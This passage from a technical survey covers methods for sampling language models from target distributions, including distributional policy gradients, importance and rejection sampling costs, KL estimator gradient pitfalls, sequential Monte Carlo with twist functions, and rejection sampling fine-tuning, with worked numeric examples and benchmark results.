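At α = 0, this is DPG for forward KL, apart from the cap. Near α = 1, every correct answer gets about 0 and every incorrect one gets about −1, so adding 1 recovers the verifier's rewards of 1 and 0. The update is then practically REINFORCE without a KL penalty, and a rare correct answer no longer counts for more than a common one. Dropping the constant factor keeps the values finite as α approaches 1. With that factor, an incorrect answer would get −1,000 at α = 0.999.

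The cap replaces the separate proposal in KL-adaptive DPG, which would have required keeping another copy of the model in memory. Without the cap, training was unstable at α = 0.5 and below. But the cap weakens the pressure toward coverage, because at α = 0 it treats any answer that is more than 11 times too rare as exactly 11 times too rare. At the start of training, p(x)/π(x) is 1/Z for every correct answer, so with an exact Z the cap would apply to every problem that the base model solves less than about 9% of the time.

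Kruszewski and colleagues estimate Z from only four answers per problem, which also limits the weights. If the base model solves a problem 1% of the time and one of the first four answers is correct, the estimate is 0.25 instead of 0.01, and that answer's ratio is 4 instead of 100.

Changing α changes both the path that training takes and the best policy that a limited model can reach. To separate the two effects, Kruszewski and colleagues propose, but have not yet run, an experiment in which α starts low and rises during training. If the resulting models were more diverse than models trained with a high α throughout, the path would matter; if not, the loss of diversity would more likely come from the optimum itself.

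## The cost of sampling from the target and estimating the divergence

A developer who cannot yet sample from the target has to estimate forward KL by reweighting texts sampled from another model. The number of texts needed grows exponentially with the target's divergence from that model.

Only about 8 in 100,000 GPT-2 texts contain the word "Wikileaks", so a developer who keeps only those has to generate an average of 12,500 texts for each one kept. The filtered distribution's KL divergence from the base model is −log 0.00008 ≈ 9.43 nats, and exp(9.43) ≈ 12,500. Khalifa and colleagues took about 48 hours to sample a million texts from GPT-2. At that speed, it takes an average of 36 minutes to generate a text with "Wikileaks". Faster hardware would shorten that time but wouldn't change the number of samples needed.

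### Effective sample size

For N texts from a proposal q, with importance weights wⱼ = P(xⱼ)/q(xⱼ), the effective sample size is

ESS = (w₁ + … + w_N)² / (w₁² + … + w_N²)

The effective sample size (ESS) equals N when all N weights are equal and 1 when a single text has all the weight. It is roughly the number of texts sampled directly from the target that would give an equally precise estimate. With the base model as the proposal and a yes-or-no test, every weight is 0 or 1, so the ESS is the number of texts that pass. Some samplers also monitor the ESS during generation. For example, the sampler in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) builds many texts token by token and resamples them when the ESS falls below a set fraction of the number of texts.

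As N grows, ESS/N approaches 1/ρ, where ρ = Σₓ p(x)²/q(x) is the average of p(x)/q(x) over texts from the target. The chi-squared divergence is ρ − 1. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) uses ρ to derive both sufficient and necessary sample sizes.

Small differences per token multiply over the length of a text. Suppose that a text is a row of coin flips, and that heads has probability 0.7 under the target and 0.5 under the proposal:

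| Flips | KL(p \|\| q) | exp(KL) | ESS as a share of N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 2.3 | 23% |
| 50 | 4.11 | 61 | 0.06% |
| 100 | 8.23 | 3,700 | 0.00004% |

### Why the cost is exponential in the divergence

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that about exp(KL(p || q)) samples from the proposal q are necessary and sufficient when log(p(x)/q(x)) stays close to its average over the target p. That average is KL(p || q), so a typical target text is about exp(KL(p || q)) times as probable under the target as under the proposal. A sample much smaller than this is therefore unlikely to contain any typical target text.

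If the log ratio typically varies by s, the theorem gives the threshold only to within a factor of roughly exp(s). For 100 coin flips, s is about 3.9, so the figure of 3,700 could be too high or too low by a factor of 50. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) removes this uncertainty with a simple condition that is necessary and sufficient. The uncertainty doesn't arise in the "Wikileaks" case, because every target text has the same ratio of 12,500.

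Estimates only begin to be usable at exp(KL) samples. A batch of 12,500 GPT-2 texts has a 37% chance of not containing "Wikileaks". Estimating Z to within about 10% takes around 100 texts that do contain it, which means sampling about 1.25 million. Chatterjee and Diaconis's general error bound would require 125 million, but they warn that their bounds may not be tight.

The effective sample size is often too pessimistic. For 100 flips, 2.8 million draws are equivalent to one target text by this measure, while the threshold is about 3,700 draws. The measure depends on the variance of the weights, which a few extremely rare and heavy draws can dominate even when the estimate is usually accurate. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) instead proposes dividing N by the exponential of the KL divergence of the normalized weights from equal weights. For a yes-or-no test with the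 base model as proposal, both measures equal the number of texts that pass.

The theorem also explains why distributional policy gradients benefit from updating the proposal. A proposal policy within 2 nats of the target needs about exp(2) ≈ 7 samples, while GPT-2 would need 12,500. When Khalifa and colleagues compared adaptive and fixed proposals on words of three frequencies, the adaptive proposal had a larger advantage for rarer words.

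### Estimating Z and the divergences

Khalifa and colleagues estimate the partition function, the forward KL and the total variation distance (TV) from the same texts. With every average taken over x from q:

Z = E[ P(x)/q(x) ]

KL(p || π) = −log Z + (1/Z) E[ (P(x)/q(x)) log(P(x)/π(x)) ]

TV(p, π) = ½ E[ | π(x)/q(x) − P(x)/(Z q(x)) | ]

These formulas are exact, but a finite sample can be badly wrong if the proposal never visits part of the target. Suppose that half of the target's texts are in English and half in French, and that the true Z is 1. The policy has the right proportions within each language but writes French only once in a million texts, and it also serves as the proposal. A batch of 10,000 texts then has a 99% chance of containing no French. Every English text has a weight of 0.5, which gives:

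| Quantity | True value | Estimate from an all-English batch |
|---|---|---|
| Z | 1 | 0.5 |
| KL(p \|\| π) | 6.2 | 0 |
| TV(p, π) | 0.5 | 0 |
| ESS as a share of N | 0.0004% | 100% |

When a batch misses half of the target, the estimate of Z is halved, and dividing by it makes the remaining texts look perfectly distributed. A training curve can therefore improve as a mode disappears. When the policy writes French once in a thousand texts, a batch contains about ten French texts with weights of 500, and the estimated KL is close to its true value of 2.8. Once French becomes much rarer, most batches contain no French texts and give an estimate of zero, even though the true KL keeps rising.

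An independent estimate of Z can reveal the error. With the correct Z of 1, the same English batch gives a forward KL of −0.35, which is impossible because KL can't be negative. The running average of Z that Khalifa and colleagues keep during training may provide this check if earlier proposals covered both languages. For a yes-or-no test, the developer can also estimate Z from the base model's pass rate. But a mode that makes up 1% of the "Wikileaks" texts appears only once in 1.25 million GPT-2 texts, so searching for it directly would be very slow. Some sequential samplers provide upper and lower bounds on Z, which can also serve as a check.

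Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the usual convergence test has a similar flaw. The test stops sampling once the estimated variance falls below a tolerance. With high probability, this happens by a sample size that depends only on the tolerance, however far apart the proposal and target are. They suggest checking instead that the heaviest sample holds, on average, a small share of the total weight. In their own counterexample, one outcome has about half of the target's probability and all the others have equal weights. The new test also wrongly indicates convergence until the sample contains that outcome.

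### Rejection and quasi-rejection sampling

Rejection sampling produces exact samples from the target if the developer knows a number M such that P(x) ≤ M q(x) for every text. The developer draws x from q and keeps it with probability P(x)/(M q(x)). On average, the developer keeps a fraction Z/M of the draws. If q is the base model and the target is defined by a yes-or-no test, M is 1 and the method reduces to discarding the texts that fail.

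A trained policy is usually a better proposal, but its M may be unknown, enormous or infinite. *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2021) proposes quasi-rejection sampling, which works with any positive M. It keeps a text x drawn from q with probability min(1, P(x)/(M q(x))), so the output distribution is proportional to min(P(x), M q(x)). Its total variation distance from the target is at most the probability that the target assigns to texts where P(x)/q(x) exceeds M, and this bound goes to zero as M grows.

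Take the three texts from the policy-gradient example, where A fails the test, P is 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C, and the target is therefore 75% B and 25% C. Suppose that a policy now writes them with probabilities of 0.2, 0.75 and 0.05. The ratio P/q is 0.4 for B and 2 for C, so the choice of M has these effects:

| M | Acceptance rate | Output: B, C | TV from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 75%, 25% | 0 |
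| 1 | 35% | 86%, 14% | 0.11 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 94%, 6% | 0.19 |

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) analyzes capped weights in terms of the target probability that the cap removes. In the middle row, the cap removes 0.05 of P's total of 0.4, or 12.5%.

Eikema and colleagues applied the method to the biographies task, in which every text had to be about a scientist and half had to be about women. Their proposal was the policy that Khalifa and colleagues had trained, and they estimated the results from a million of its texts:

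| Sampler | About scientists | About women |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.8% | 7.5% |
| Trained policy alone | 69.0% | 27.3% |
| Keeping 1 text in 10 | 99.7% | 44.8% |
| Keeping 1 text in 1,000 | 99.8% | 49.5% |

Most of the improvement took only a modest amount of sampling, although the total variation distance was still 0.27 when the sampler kept one text in ten. Paraphrasing a sentence was harder. The proposal was a model that translated the sentence into German and back, and for one of three sentences the distance was still 0.42 when the sampler kept one text in 100,000.

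For "Wikileaks", the trained policy was a better proposal than GPT-2 with any of five prompts about the organization, and the prompts varied widely in quality. But Eikema and colleagues estimate the distances by importance sampling from the proposal, so a missing mode can distort these estimates too. In the English and French example, exact sampling needs M = 500,000, but if a batch contains no French, M = 0.5 already appears to give exact sampling.

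### Markov chain methods

A Markov chain sampler starts from one text and repeatedly changes it. In the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, the developer proposes a new text x′ given the current text x and accepts it with probability

min( 1, P(x′) q(x | x′) / ( P(x) q(x′ | x) ) )

If the developer rejects the proposal, the chain stays at x for another step. Z cancels from the ratio, so the developer doesn't need to know it. As long as the chain can reach every text in the target and does not cycle, its distribution approaches the target from any starting point. The mixing time is the number of steps the distribution takes to come within a chosen total variation distance of the target.

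For text, the mixing time can be very long. *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (Du, Amini and colleagues, 2024) notes that random edits are almost never accepted. Gibbs sampling, which redraws one word given all the others, must compare every word in the vocabulary at each step. Gradients can guide the moves in continuous spaces. According to *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026), the standard gradient methods need continuous inputs, whereas Metropolis–Hastings and Gibbs sampling work directly on discrete ones.

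Several researchers have adapted the gradient methods to move through the space of word embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside a model. Du and colleagues show that three such samplers do not generally converge to their intended distributions. In a toy model with a two-word vocabulary, one sampler ended far from the target, and another came close for some step sizes but never matched it. These errors affected the text, since Du and colleagues' corrected samplers generally produced more fluent text and followed the constraints better.

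A sampler can instead propose a completely new text from a trained policy at each step. Eikema and colleagues found that these global proposals produced much better text than local edits at similar efficiency. They still preferred quasi-rejection sampling, because successive texts in a chain are correlated and the chain gives no direct estimate of its distance from the target.

Global proposals do not solve the missing-mode problem either. In the English and French example, a chain at an English text receives a French proposal about once in a million steps. Once it accepts one, it rejects nearly every English proposal and stays in French for about a million steps. Over a long enough run, it spends half its time in each language, as it should, but a run of 10,000 steps would almost certainly contain only one language.

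### Guaranteed generation

*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* presents GUARD, which trains a policy π to approximate the filtered distribution f by minimizing forward KL, then applies the simplest form of rejection, sampling from π until a text passes the test. Every output satisfies the constraint if the test is correct, but passing texts keep the policy's relative probabilities instead of the base model's. The last row of the three-text table, where the sampler keeps every text that passes, is an example.

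Let π_b be the distribution of the policy's passing texts and R the share of texts that pass. For each passing text, π(x) = R π_b(x), so

KL(f || π) = KL(f || π_b) − log R

The first term on the right measures the error that remains after rejection, and −log R measures how much computation sampling takes. In the three-text example, the terms are 0.18 and 0.22, which add up to the forward KL of 0.40. Since neither term can be negative, lowering the forward KL limits both.

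The researchers tested GUARD on two tasks that the base model rarely passed. In one, Gemma-2B had to include "amazing" in a 30-token text. In the other, a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on short stories had to give a story with a negative opening a very positive ending.

| Task | Base model's pass rate | Trained policy's pass rate | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| "amazing" | 0.23% | 41.6% | about 180 times |
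| Positive ending | 0.5% | 30.6% | about 60 times |

Training on the first task had a sampling budget of 800,000 texts. The trained policy needs about 2.4 draws per passing text instead of 435, so the draws it saves equal that budget after roughly 1,850 passing texts. This estimate leaves out the computation for the training updates, but it suggests that GUARD makes sense for a constraint that a developer will use many times.

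Prompting the base model to include "amazing" also gave a high pass rate without any training. But the texts were far from the filtered distribution, repeated one another more, and usually put the word near the beginning. In texts from the filtered distribution and from GUARD, the word's position was spread fairly evenly. The most efficient approach was to train with distributional policy gradients, using the prompted model as the first proposal so that early batches contained enough passing texts.

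### Gradient errors in reverse-KL training

Estimating reverse KL doesn't require exponentially many samples, because the texts are sampled from the policy. The unknown log Z also cancels when a developer compares two policies. In the English and French example, the average of log(π(x)/P(x)) is 0.69 for the nearly all-English policy and 0 for one that matches the target. A small batch is enough to detect this difference.

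Current training code often gets the gradient wrong, however. The usual KL penalty, KL(π || a), has two common estimators, known as K1 and K3. For a text x from the policy,

K1 = log( π(x)/a(x) )

K3 = a(x)/π(x) − 1 + log( π(x)/a(x) )

K1 and K3 both average to KL(π || a), and K3 usually has lower variance. A developer can subtract either from the reward as a fixed number or add it to the loss and differentiate it. Changing the policy affects the divergence through each text's log ratio and through which texts the policy generates. Differentiating the estimate in the loss captures only the first effect, and putting it in the reward captures only the second. For K1 the first effect averages to zero, so K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) found estimators incorrectly used as losses in open-source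 projects and published pseudocode, including GRPO's.

The size of the error is easy to calculate when there are only two outcomes. Suppose that the base model writes about women half the time and the policy 10% of the time, and that one adjustable score controls the policy's share through the function σ. A negative gradient then means that training raises the share toward 50%. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested the same four combinations on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they trained on mathematics problems:

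| Estimator and placement | Average gradient in the example | Training in Shah and colleagues' tests |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | −0.20 (correct) | stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | +0.20 | partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | −0.40 | stable |

Putting K1 in the loss adds noise but no penalty. Putting K3 in the reward moves the policy away from the target. K3 is 2.39 for a biography of a woman and 0.14 for any other biography, so treating it as a fixed penalty discourages the texts that the policy already writes too rarely. This may help explain the collapse, which Shah and colleagues attribute to high bias and variance.

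GRPO uses K3 in the loss, which in this example gives the gradient of KL(a || π), as GX-Chen and colleagues also suspected. Tang and Munos call that direction "reverse", although most papers on distribution matching would call it forward. For longer texts, the code usually sums the gradients of the individual tokens. Each of these is the gradient of a forward KL from the base model, but the preceding tokens come from the policy. Tang and Munos note that the sum is not the gradient of any established divergence between whole texts.

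The practical effect depends on how far the policy is from the reference model. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with β = 0.001, K3 in the loss and a correct token-level gradient gave similar rewards at the same KL. When they trained the 8B model to imitate a 70B model, a much more distant reference, the correct gradient reduced the KL, but K3 in the loss made little progress. A gradient that also counted each token's effect on later tokens reduced the KL faster still.

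Shah and colleagues found larger differences in ordinary reward training. With β = 0.05, Qwen's average scores were about 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics tests and 19% higher on college science questions when K1 was in the reward than when K3 was in the loss. For Llama, the improvements were about 16% and 4%. But the two penalties differ in strength at the same β, as the gradients of −0.20 and −0.40 illustrate. Both methods did better with a smaller β, so this difference could account for part of the gap.

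## Sequential Monte Carlo sampling from the target

Rejection and importance sampling evaluate a text only once it is complete, so they use as much computation on texts that went wrong at the first word as on texts that succeed. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) also evaluates partial texts. It generates several texts in parallel, drops those that look unlikely to score well and copies the promising ones. SMC runs at generation time and does not change the base model's parameters.

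### A two-token example

Suppose a text has two tokens. The base model writes A first with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. The complete text passes a test with probability 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B. Passing texts that start with A make up 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 of the base model's output, and passing texts that start with B make up 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Z is therefore 0.18, and texts from the filtered distribution start with A half the time.

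Banning any token that would make the text fail enforces the test with little compute. Neither A nor B guarantees failure, so the sampler keeps the base model's probabilities for the first token and writes A 90% of the time. It then bans the failing choices for the last token. Every output passes, but A is still nine times as common as B, and the forward KL from the target is 0.51 nats.

*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) calls this method locally constrained decoding. Developers often use it to make a model's output follow the grammar of a programming language. It looks only one token ahead, so it can choose a likely beginning that permits only poor continuations.

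### Twist functions

A twist function ψ supplies the missing forecast. For a partial text, it estimates the average score that the text would get if the base model finished it:

ψ(x₁, …, xₜ) ≈ E[ P(x)/a(x) ], where the base model a writes the rest of x

For a yes-or-no test, P(x)/a(x) is b(x), so the exact twist is the probability of passing. In the example, ψ(A) = 0.1 and ψ(B) = 0.9. Multiplying the base model's probabilities by these values gives 0.09 for both tokens, so A and B are equally probable, as they are under the target.

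The exact twist of a partial text is also the average of the twists one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. For the empty text, this average is Z = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, point out the parallel with reinforcement learning. For a reward-tilted target, the logarithm of the twist is a value function up to a factor of β, so the twist plays the role of a critic.

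Computing the exact twist is generally intractable, for the same reason that no efficient policy can match every filtered distribution. Developers therefore learn a twist, write one by hand or estimate it from trial completions. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the example of a handwritten twist that favors partial sentences containing words typical of the desired construction. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) uses a similar substitute, which it calls a shaping function, to sample from a combination of several models.

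### Extend, weight and resample

Researchers call the partial texts particles. With N particles, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with N empty texts.
2. Extend each particle by one token from a proposal q, which can be the base model.
3. Give each particle the weight w = [ a(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) / q(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ] · ψ(x₁, …, xₜ) / ψ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).
4. Resample by drawing N particles with replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights. Copies of the same particle then continue separately.
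5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the texts are complete. For the last token, use the real score P(x)/a(x) in place of the twist.

Multiplying the weights of one text cancels the intermediate twists and leaves its ordinary importance weight, P(x)/q(x). A bad twist therefore makes the sampler less efficient but does not change its target. Without resampling, the algorithm is plain importance sampling.

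Suppose the twist for A is 0.2 instead of the correct 0.1, and the proposal picks each token in proportion to a times ψ, so it picks A two-thirds of the time. At the last token, texts that start with A get a weight of 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 and those that start with B get 0.9/0.9 = 1, so A and B end up with equal total weight. This correction requires several particles because weights only matter relative to each other, and a single particle would still start with A two-thirds of the time.

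The proposal also matters. If ten particles take their first token from the base model, there is a 35% chance that none of them starts with B, and resampling can't create a B. Zhao and colleagues' twist-induced proposal avoids this by picking tokens in proportion to a times ψ. With the exact twist, a single particle is enough to sample from the target. But the proposal requires the twist of every possible next token. A neural network can output all of these at once, but a test that runs a program can't.

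### When resampling destroys diversity

Resampling copies some partial texts and permanently discards others. If ten particles have equal weights and the sampler still draws ten replacements independently, about a third of the particles disappear each time. On average, it takes fewer than 20 such rounds until all ten descend from the same particle and so begin with the same text.

Loula and colleagues therefore resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold, such as a third of N. For Python programs, they also compare particles after complete lines instead of after each token. Another remedy is systematic resampling, which uses one random number for all the draws and keeps every particle when the weights are equal.

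An overconfident twist is more harmful. For reasoning problems, the usual twist is a process reward model, which scores partial solutions. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (Giannone, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that such a model rated partial solutions higher than their eventual success rate justified. A few particles then received nearly all the weight early, and the sampler discarded partial solutions that might have led to correct answers. Accuracy increased with effective sample size.

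Their remedy is to flatten the resampling probabilities when the effective sample size is low during the first half of a solution. On 128 problems from the MATH500 benchmark, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 60.2% to 66.4%. The 7B model improved from 70.3% to 71.1%, a difference of one problem.

Competition between particles causes errors even when the twist is exact. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reject, Resample, Repeat* that, even with an exact twist, SMC with the base model as its proposal can need on the order of √H particles for a text of H steps. They also prove an upper bound on the sampler's total variation distance from the target. For 100 steps, an exact twist and tokens that at most double the twist, the bound guarantees a distance of at most 0.1 only with 2 million particles. Their experiments on mathematics used 32, so the bound is not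 very informative at practical particle counts.

*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) likewise finds that one particle can suffice with an optimal proposal if the twist's errors are small enough, whereas using the base model as the proposal may require many. Golowich and colleagues show that, with an imperfect twist, any particle method that does not look ahead needs more particles as texts get longer.

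### Contrastive twist learning

Zhao and colleagues train a network to output the twist. Let p(x₁, …, xₜ) be the probability that a text from the target begins with these tokens, and let p_ψ(x₁, …, xₜ) be proportional to a(x₁, …, xₜ) ψ(x₁, …, xₜ). Contrastive twist learning minimizes a forward KL at every length:

Σₜ KL( p(x₁, …, xₜ) || p_ψ(x₁, …, xₜ) )

Gradient descent on this sum moves the twist's parameters in the direction

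Σₜ ( E[∇ log ψ] over beginnings from p − E[∇ log ψ] over beginnings from p_ψ )

The update raises the twist for beginnings of target texts and lowers it for beginnings that the current twist favors. Zhao and colleagues chose forward KL because it is mass-covering. If the twist is close to zero for part of the target, the sampler drops that part before it can compute the texts' real scores.

Training requires texts sampled from the target. These can come from rejection sampling or from SMC that uses the current twist and takes the real scores as the final weights.

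A policy trained with DPG cannot directly supply the twists, because it learns which continuations of a given beginning are better, while resampling has to compare different beginnings. Multiplying the twists for all continuations of one beginning by ten doesn't change the next-token probabilities, but it makes resampling ten times as likely to keep that beginning. Zhao and colleagues found that resampling with scores learned this way could be worse than not resampling.

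### Two-sided bounds on log Z

The product of the average weights from every step is an unbiased estimate of Z. Because the logarithm is concave, the expected logarithm of this estimate is a lower bound L on log Z.

For an upper bound U, Zhao and colleagues place one exact sample from the target among the particles and make sure that it survives every resampling step. The average logarithm of the estimate from such runs is at least log Z. If s is the distribution of a text drawn from the ordinary sampler's final particles, the gap limits its divergence from the target in both directions:

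KL(s || p) + KL(p || s) ≤ U − L

The bounds also help evaluate any trained policy, because its forward and reverse KL both depend on log Z. They can expose the missing mode in the English and French example, where the policy wrote French only once in a million texts. With batches of 10,000 texts and no resampling, L is about −0.65. Half of the exact samples are French, each with a weight of 500,000, so U is about 1.64. The gap of 2.29 nats is a clear warning and is close to the sampler's true combined divergence of 2.26.

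The check needs several exact samples. A single sample would be in English half of the time, and the two estimates would then usually agree on the wrong value. Exact samples can take a lot of compute to produce, but some tasks make them easy to get. In infilling, for example, a model writes the text that leads up to a given ending. To test this, a developer can generate a longer text with the model and treat its last tokens as the given ending. The beginning is then an exact sample from the target for that ending.

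Zhao and colleagues used the bounds to compare the twist-induced proposal, without resampling, with policies trained by DPG and by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that here minimized reverse KL. The tasks were 20-token stories that a classifier rates as toxic, 10-token one-star reviews, and 15-token infilling. Each cell gives the forward KL, then the reverse KL:

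| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twist learning | 1.07, 1.11 | 0.47, 0.55 | 8.9, 23.9 |
| DPG | 1.12, 1.09 | 0.57, 0.72 | 4.9, 13.3 |
| PPO | 1.32, 0.98 | 0.87, 1.04 | 14.1, 19.4 |

Both methods that train on forward KL had lower forward KL than PPO on every task. PPO had the lowest reverse KL only for toxic stories. DPG did best on infilling, where it could train on exact samples. The models were small, and the texts were far shorter than a normal answer.

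Another experiment used a threshold so strict that finding one exact sample could take hundreds of thousands of attempts. Importance sampling from the base model generally found no text that met it. Resampling with learned twists eventually gave tight bounds, but the twist-induced proposal needed orders of magnitude fewer particles. Once the proposal used the twists, resampling made no difference.

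### Constrained generation

Loula and colleagues avoid training by using checks that can already run on partial outputs. For example, the sampler runs the finished lines of a partial program on a test case, or checks that the columns in a partial database query exist in the chosen tables. Where a grammar is available, it restricts the next token, and the weights correct the resulting distortion. In the two-token example, the permitted last tokens have a total probability of 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B, and multiplying each sample's weight by the matching total corrects the relative probabilities of A and B.

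They compared methods on four tasks, with ten particles for importance sampling and SMC. Molecules have a drug-likeness score between 0 and 1, and the other tasks have an accuracy:

| Method | Planning goals | Data science code | Database queries | Molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.3% | 21.3% | 53.1% | 0.13 |
| Grammar only, token by token | 8.6% | not used | 55.9% | 0.19 |
| Importance sampling with all checks | 25.7% | 34.6% | 61.8% | 0.40 |
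| SMC with all checks | 41.9% | 40.7% | 62.0% | 0.58 |

The fair comparison is between the last two rows, because the base model writes only one text per answer. Resampling helped on every task except database queries. On three of the four tasks, SMC matched or beat importance sampling with a tenth of the particles. The checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token. Loula and colleagues also found that, for a typical problem from each task, methods with better scores tended to be closer to the target in reverse KL.

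### Reasoning under a reward model

Feng, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, turned to SMC because checking only finished solutions requires many samples. Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025), in *Rollout Roulette*, tested a related method, particle filtering, with a 7-billion-parameter process reward model. They compared it with best-of-N, which generates N answers independently and keeps the one with the highest score, and with a parallel form of beam search. Each method could generate 64 answers per problem. Accuracy on MATH500 was:

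| Model | One answer | Best-of-N | Parallel beam search | Particle filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.8% | 46.6% | 52.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.9% | 58.6% | 65.7% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70.0% | 82.6% | 83.4% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.6% | 83.0% | 85.4% | 87.0% |

With the 8B Llama model, beam search needed 128 answers to match particle filtering with 8. The advantage was smaller for the models specialized in mathematics. Generating the same number of answers also doesn't take quite the same compute, because particle filtering calls the reward model after every step, while best-of-N calls it once per answer. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that running the reward model can add considerable delay.

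Giannone and colleagues' results for ordinary particle filtering are more mixed. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, particle filtering solved 60.2% of their MATH500 problems, compared with 57.8% for best-of-N and 62.5% for beam search. On the harder OmniMath benchmark, it did slightly worse than both. Golowich and colleagues ran SMC and best-of-N, each with N = 32, 100 times on every MATH500 problem. SMC was at least as accurate as best-of-N on the vast majority of problems.

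These gains in accuracy are weak evidence of better sampling from the target. Puri and colleagues resample in proportion to the exponential of the current score, without dividing by the previous one, so earlier scores do not cancel. If two partial solutions keep scores of 0.9 and 0.1 for ten steps, the weights favor the better one by a factor of about 3,000. With exact twists of 0.9 and 0.1, the factor would be 9. Golowich and colleagues varied how sharply the reward model separated good from bad partial solutions, and a worse fit to the target often gave higher accuracy. They suspect that sharper scores remove wrong solutions more effectively but also lose some correct ones. Losing correct solutions is acceptable when a user needs only one, but not when the goal is to preserve the variety of the target.

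Some methods need no reward model because they sample from a distribution proportional to a(x)^α, with α > 1. This is the reward-tilted distribution for the reward log a(x), with 1/β = α − 1, so it favors texts that already have high probability under the base model. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) sampled from it with a Markov chain and matched the single-answer accuracy of a model trained with reinforcement learning. *Power-SMC* (2026) replaces the chain, which must revise one text repeatedly, with particles that run in parallel. *The Model Knows, the Decoder Finds* (2026) estimates the twist from short trial continuations and reports better accuracy for the same running time.

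### Compute per answer and the cost of training

SMC with ten particles generates about ten texts for every answer, and this number doesn't fall as the developer produces more answers. Total computation is therefore about ten times that of generating a single text, though running the particles in parallel can keep the delay from growing as much. The ten final texts also share ancestors, so a user who wants ten independent samples has to run the sampler ten times.

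Learned twists require training, which took Zhao and colleagues at most nine hours per twist on one GPU. A small network on top of the base model added little computation per token, while a separate network for the twist roughly doubled it. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) also notes that a twist-induced proposal needs two forward passes. Handwritten checks like Loula and colleagues' require no training, and a developer can change them between requests.

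If the constraint stays the same, training a policy eventually requires generating fewer texts than using SMC for every answer. On GUARD's "amazing" task, the trained policy needs 2.4 draws per answer. Even if SMC needed only ten particles, the policy would save 7.6 texts per answer and offset its sampling budget of 800,000 texts after about 105,000 answers. A developer can also use SMC to collect texts from the target and then train a policy on them, so that later answers need no search.

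## Training a model on filtered samples or by probability balance

Distributional policy gradients (DPG) train a model to match a target distribution, using importance-weighted samples from a proposal distribution. A developer can avoid importance weights by training on texts that a filter has accepted, or by adjusting the model until each text's probability agrees with its score.

### Rejection sampling fine-tuning

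In rejection sampling fine-tuning, a developer samples texts from the base model, discards those that fail a test, and trains the model on the rest. The accepted texts are exact samples from the filtered distribution f, so maximum-likelihood training on them minimizes the forward KL divergence KL(f || π). Kruszewski and colleagues describe this method as DPG with a fixed set of samples from the base model.

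Training on all the accepted texts weights each prompt in proportion to the base model's success rate on it. Conditional DPG removes this imbalance by dividing by Z_c. Training on an equal number of accepted answers per prompt also removes it, but a problem that the base model solves 1% of the time then needs 50 times as many samples as one it solves half the time.

### What repetition does to the target

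Developers often repeat the procedure with samples from the newly trained model. A larger share of these samples passes the test than with the base model, so each round yields more accepted texts for the same computation.

With a yes-or-no test, filtering again doesn't change the ideal target f, because every text in f already passes. But training produces a policy π₁ that only approximates f, and the second round's target is the passing texts of π₁, in the proportions π₁ gives them. The base model is no longer part of the calculation, so nothing corrects the first round's errors, and later rounds add their own.

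Some of these errors are random. An answer that makes up 2% of the filtered distribution has a 13% chance of being absent from a set of 100 accepted texts. A model that copied its training set exactly could then never produce that answer in any later round. For such a model, the probability that two random answers differ falls by an average of 1% per round, or about 40% over 50 rounds. Real networks generalize beyond their training texts, which slows this loss of diversity but can introduce a steady bias. If each round makes long proofs 10% less likely relative to short ones, ten rounds cut their relative probability by 65%. Weighting each accepted text by a(x)/π₁(x) would restore the base model's proportions, but the method would then be the same as DPG.

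With graded rewards, a developer can weight each text by exp(r(x)/β) instead of accepting or rejecting it. One round gives the reward-tilted distribution, proportional to a(x) exp(r(x)/β). The second round applies the same weights to that result, and after k rounds the ideal target is

P(x) = a(x) exp(k r(x)/β)

Even with perfect fitting, then, k rounds at β have the same target as a single round at β/k. For the earlier example of three texts with rewards 0, 1 and 2, and β = 1:

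| Rounds | Probabilities of the three texts | KL from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.28, 0.38, 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.07, 0.27, 0.66 | 1.06 |
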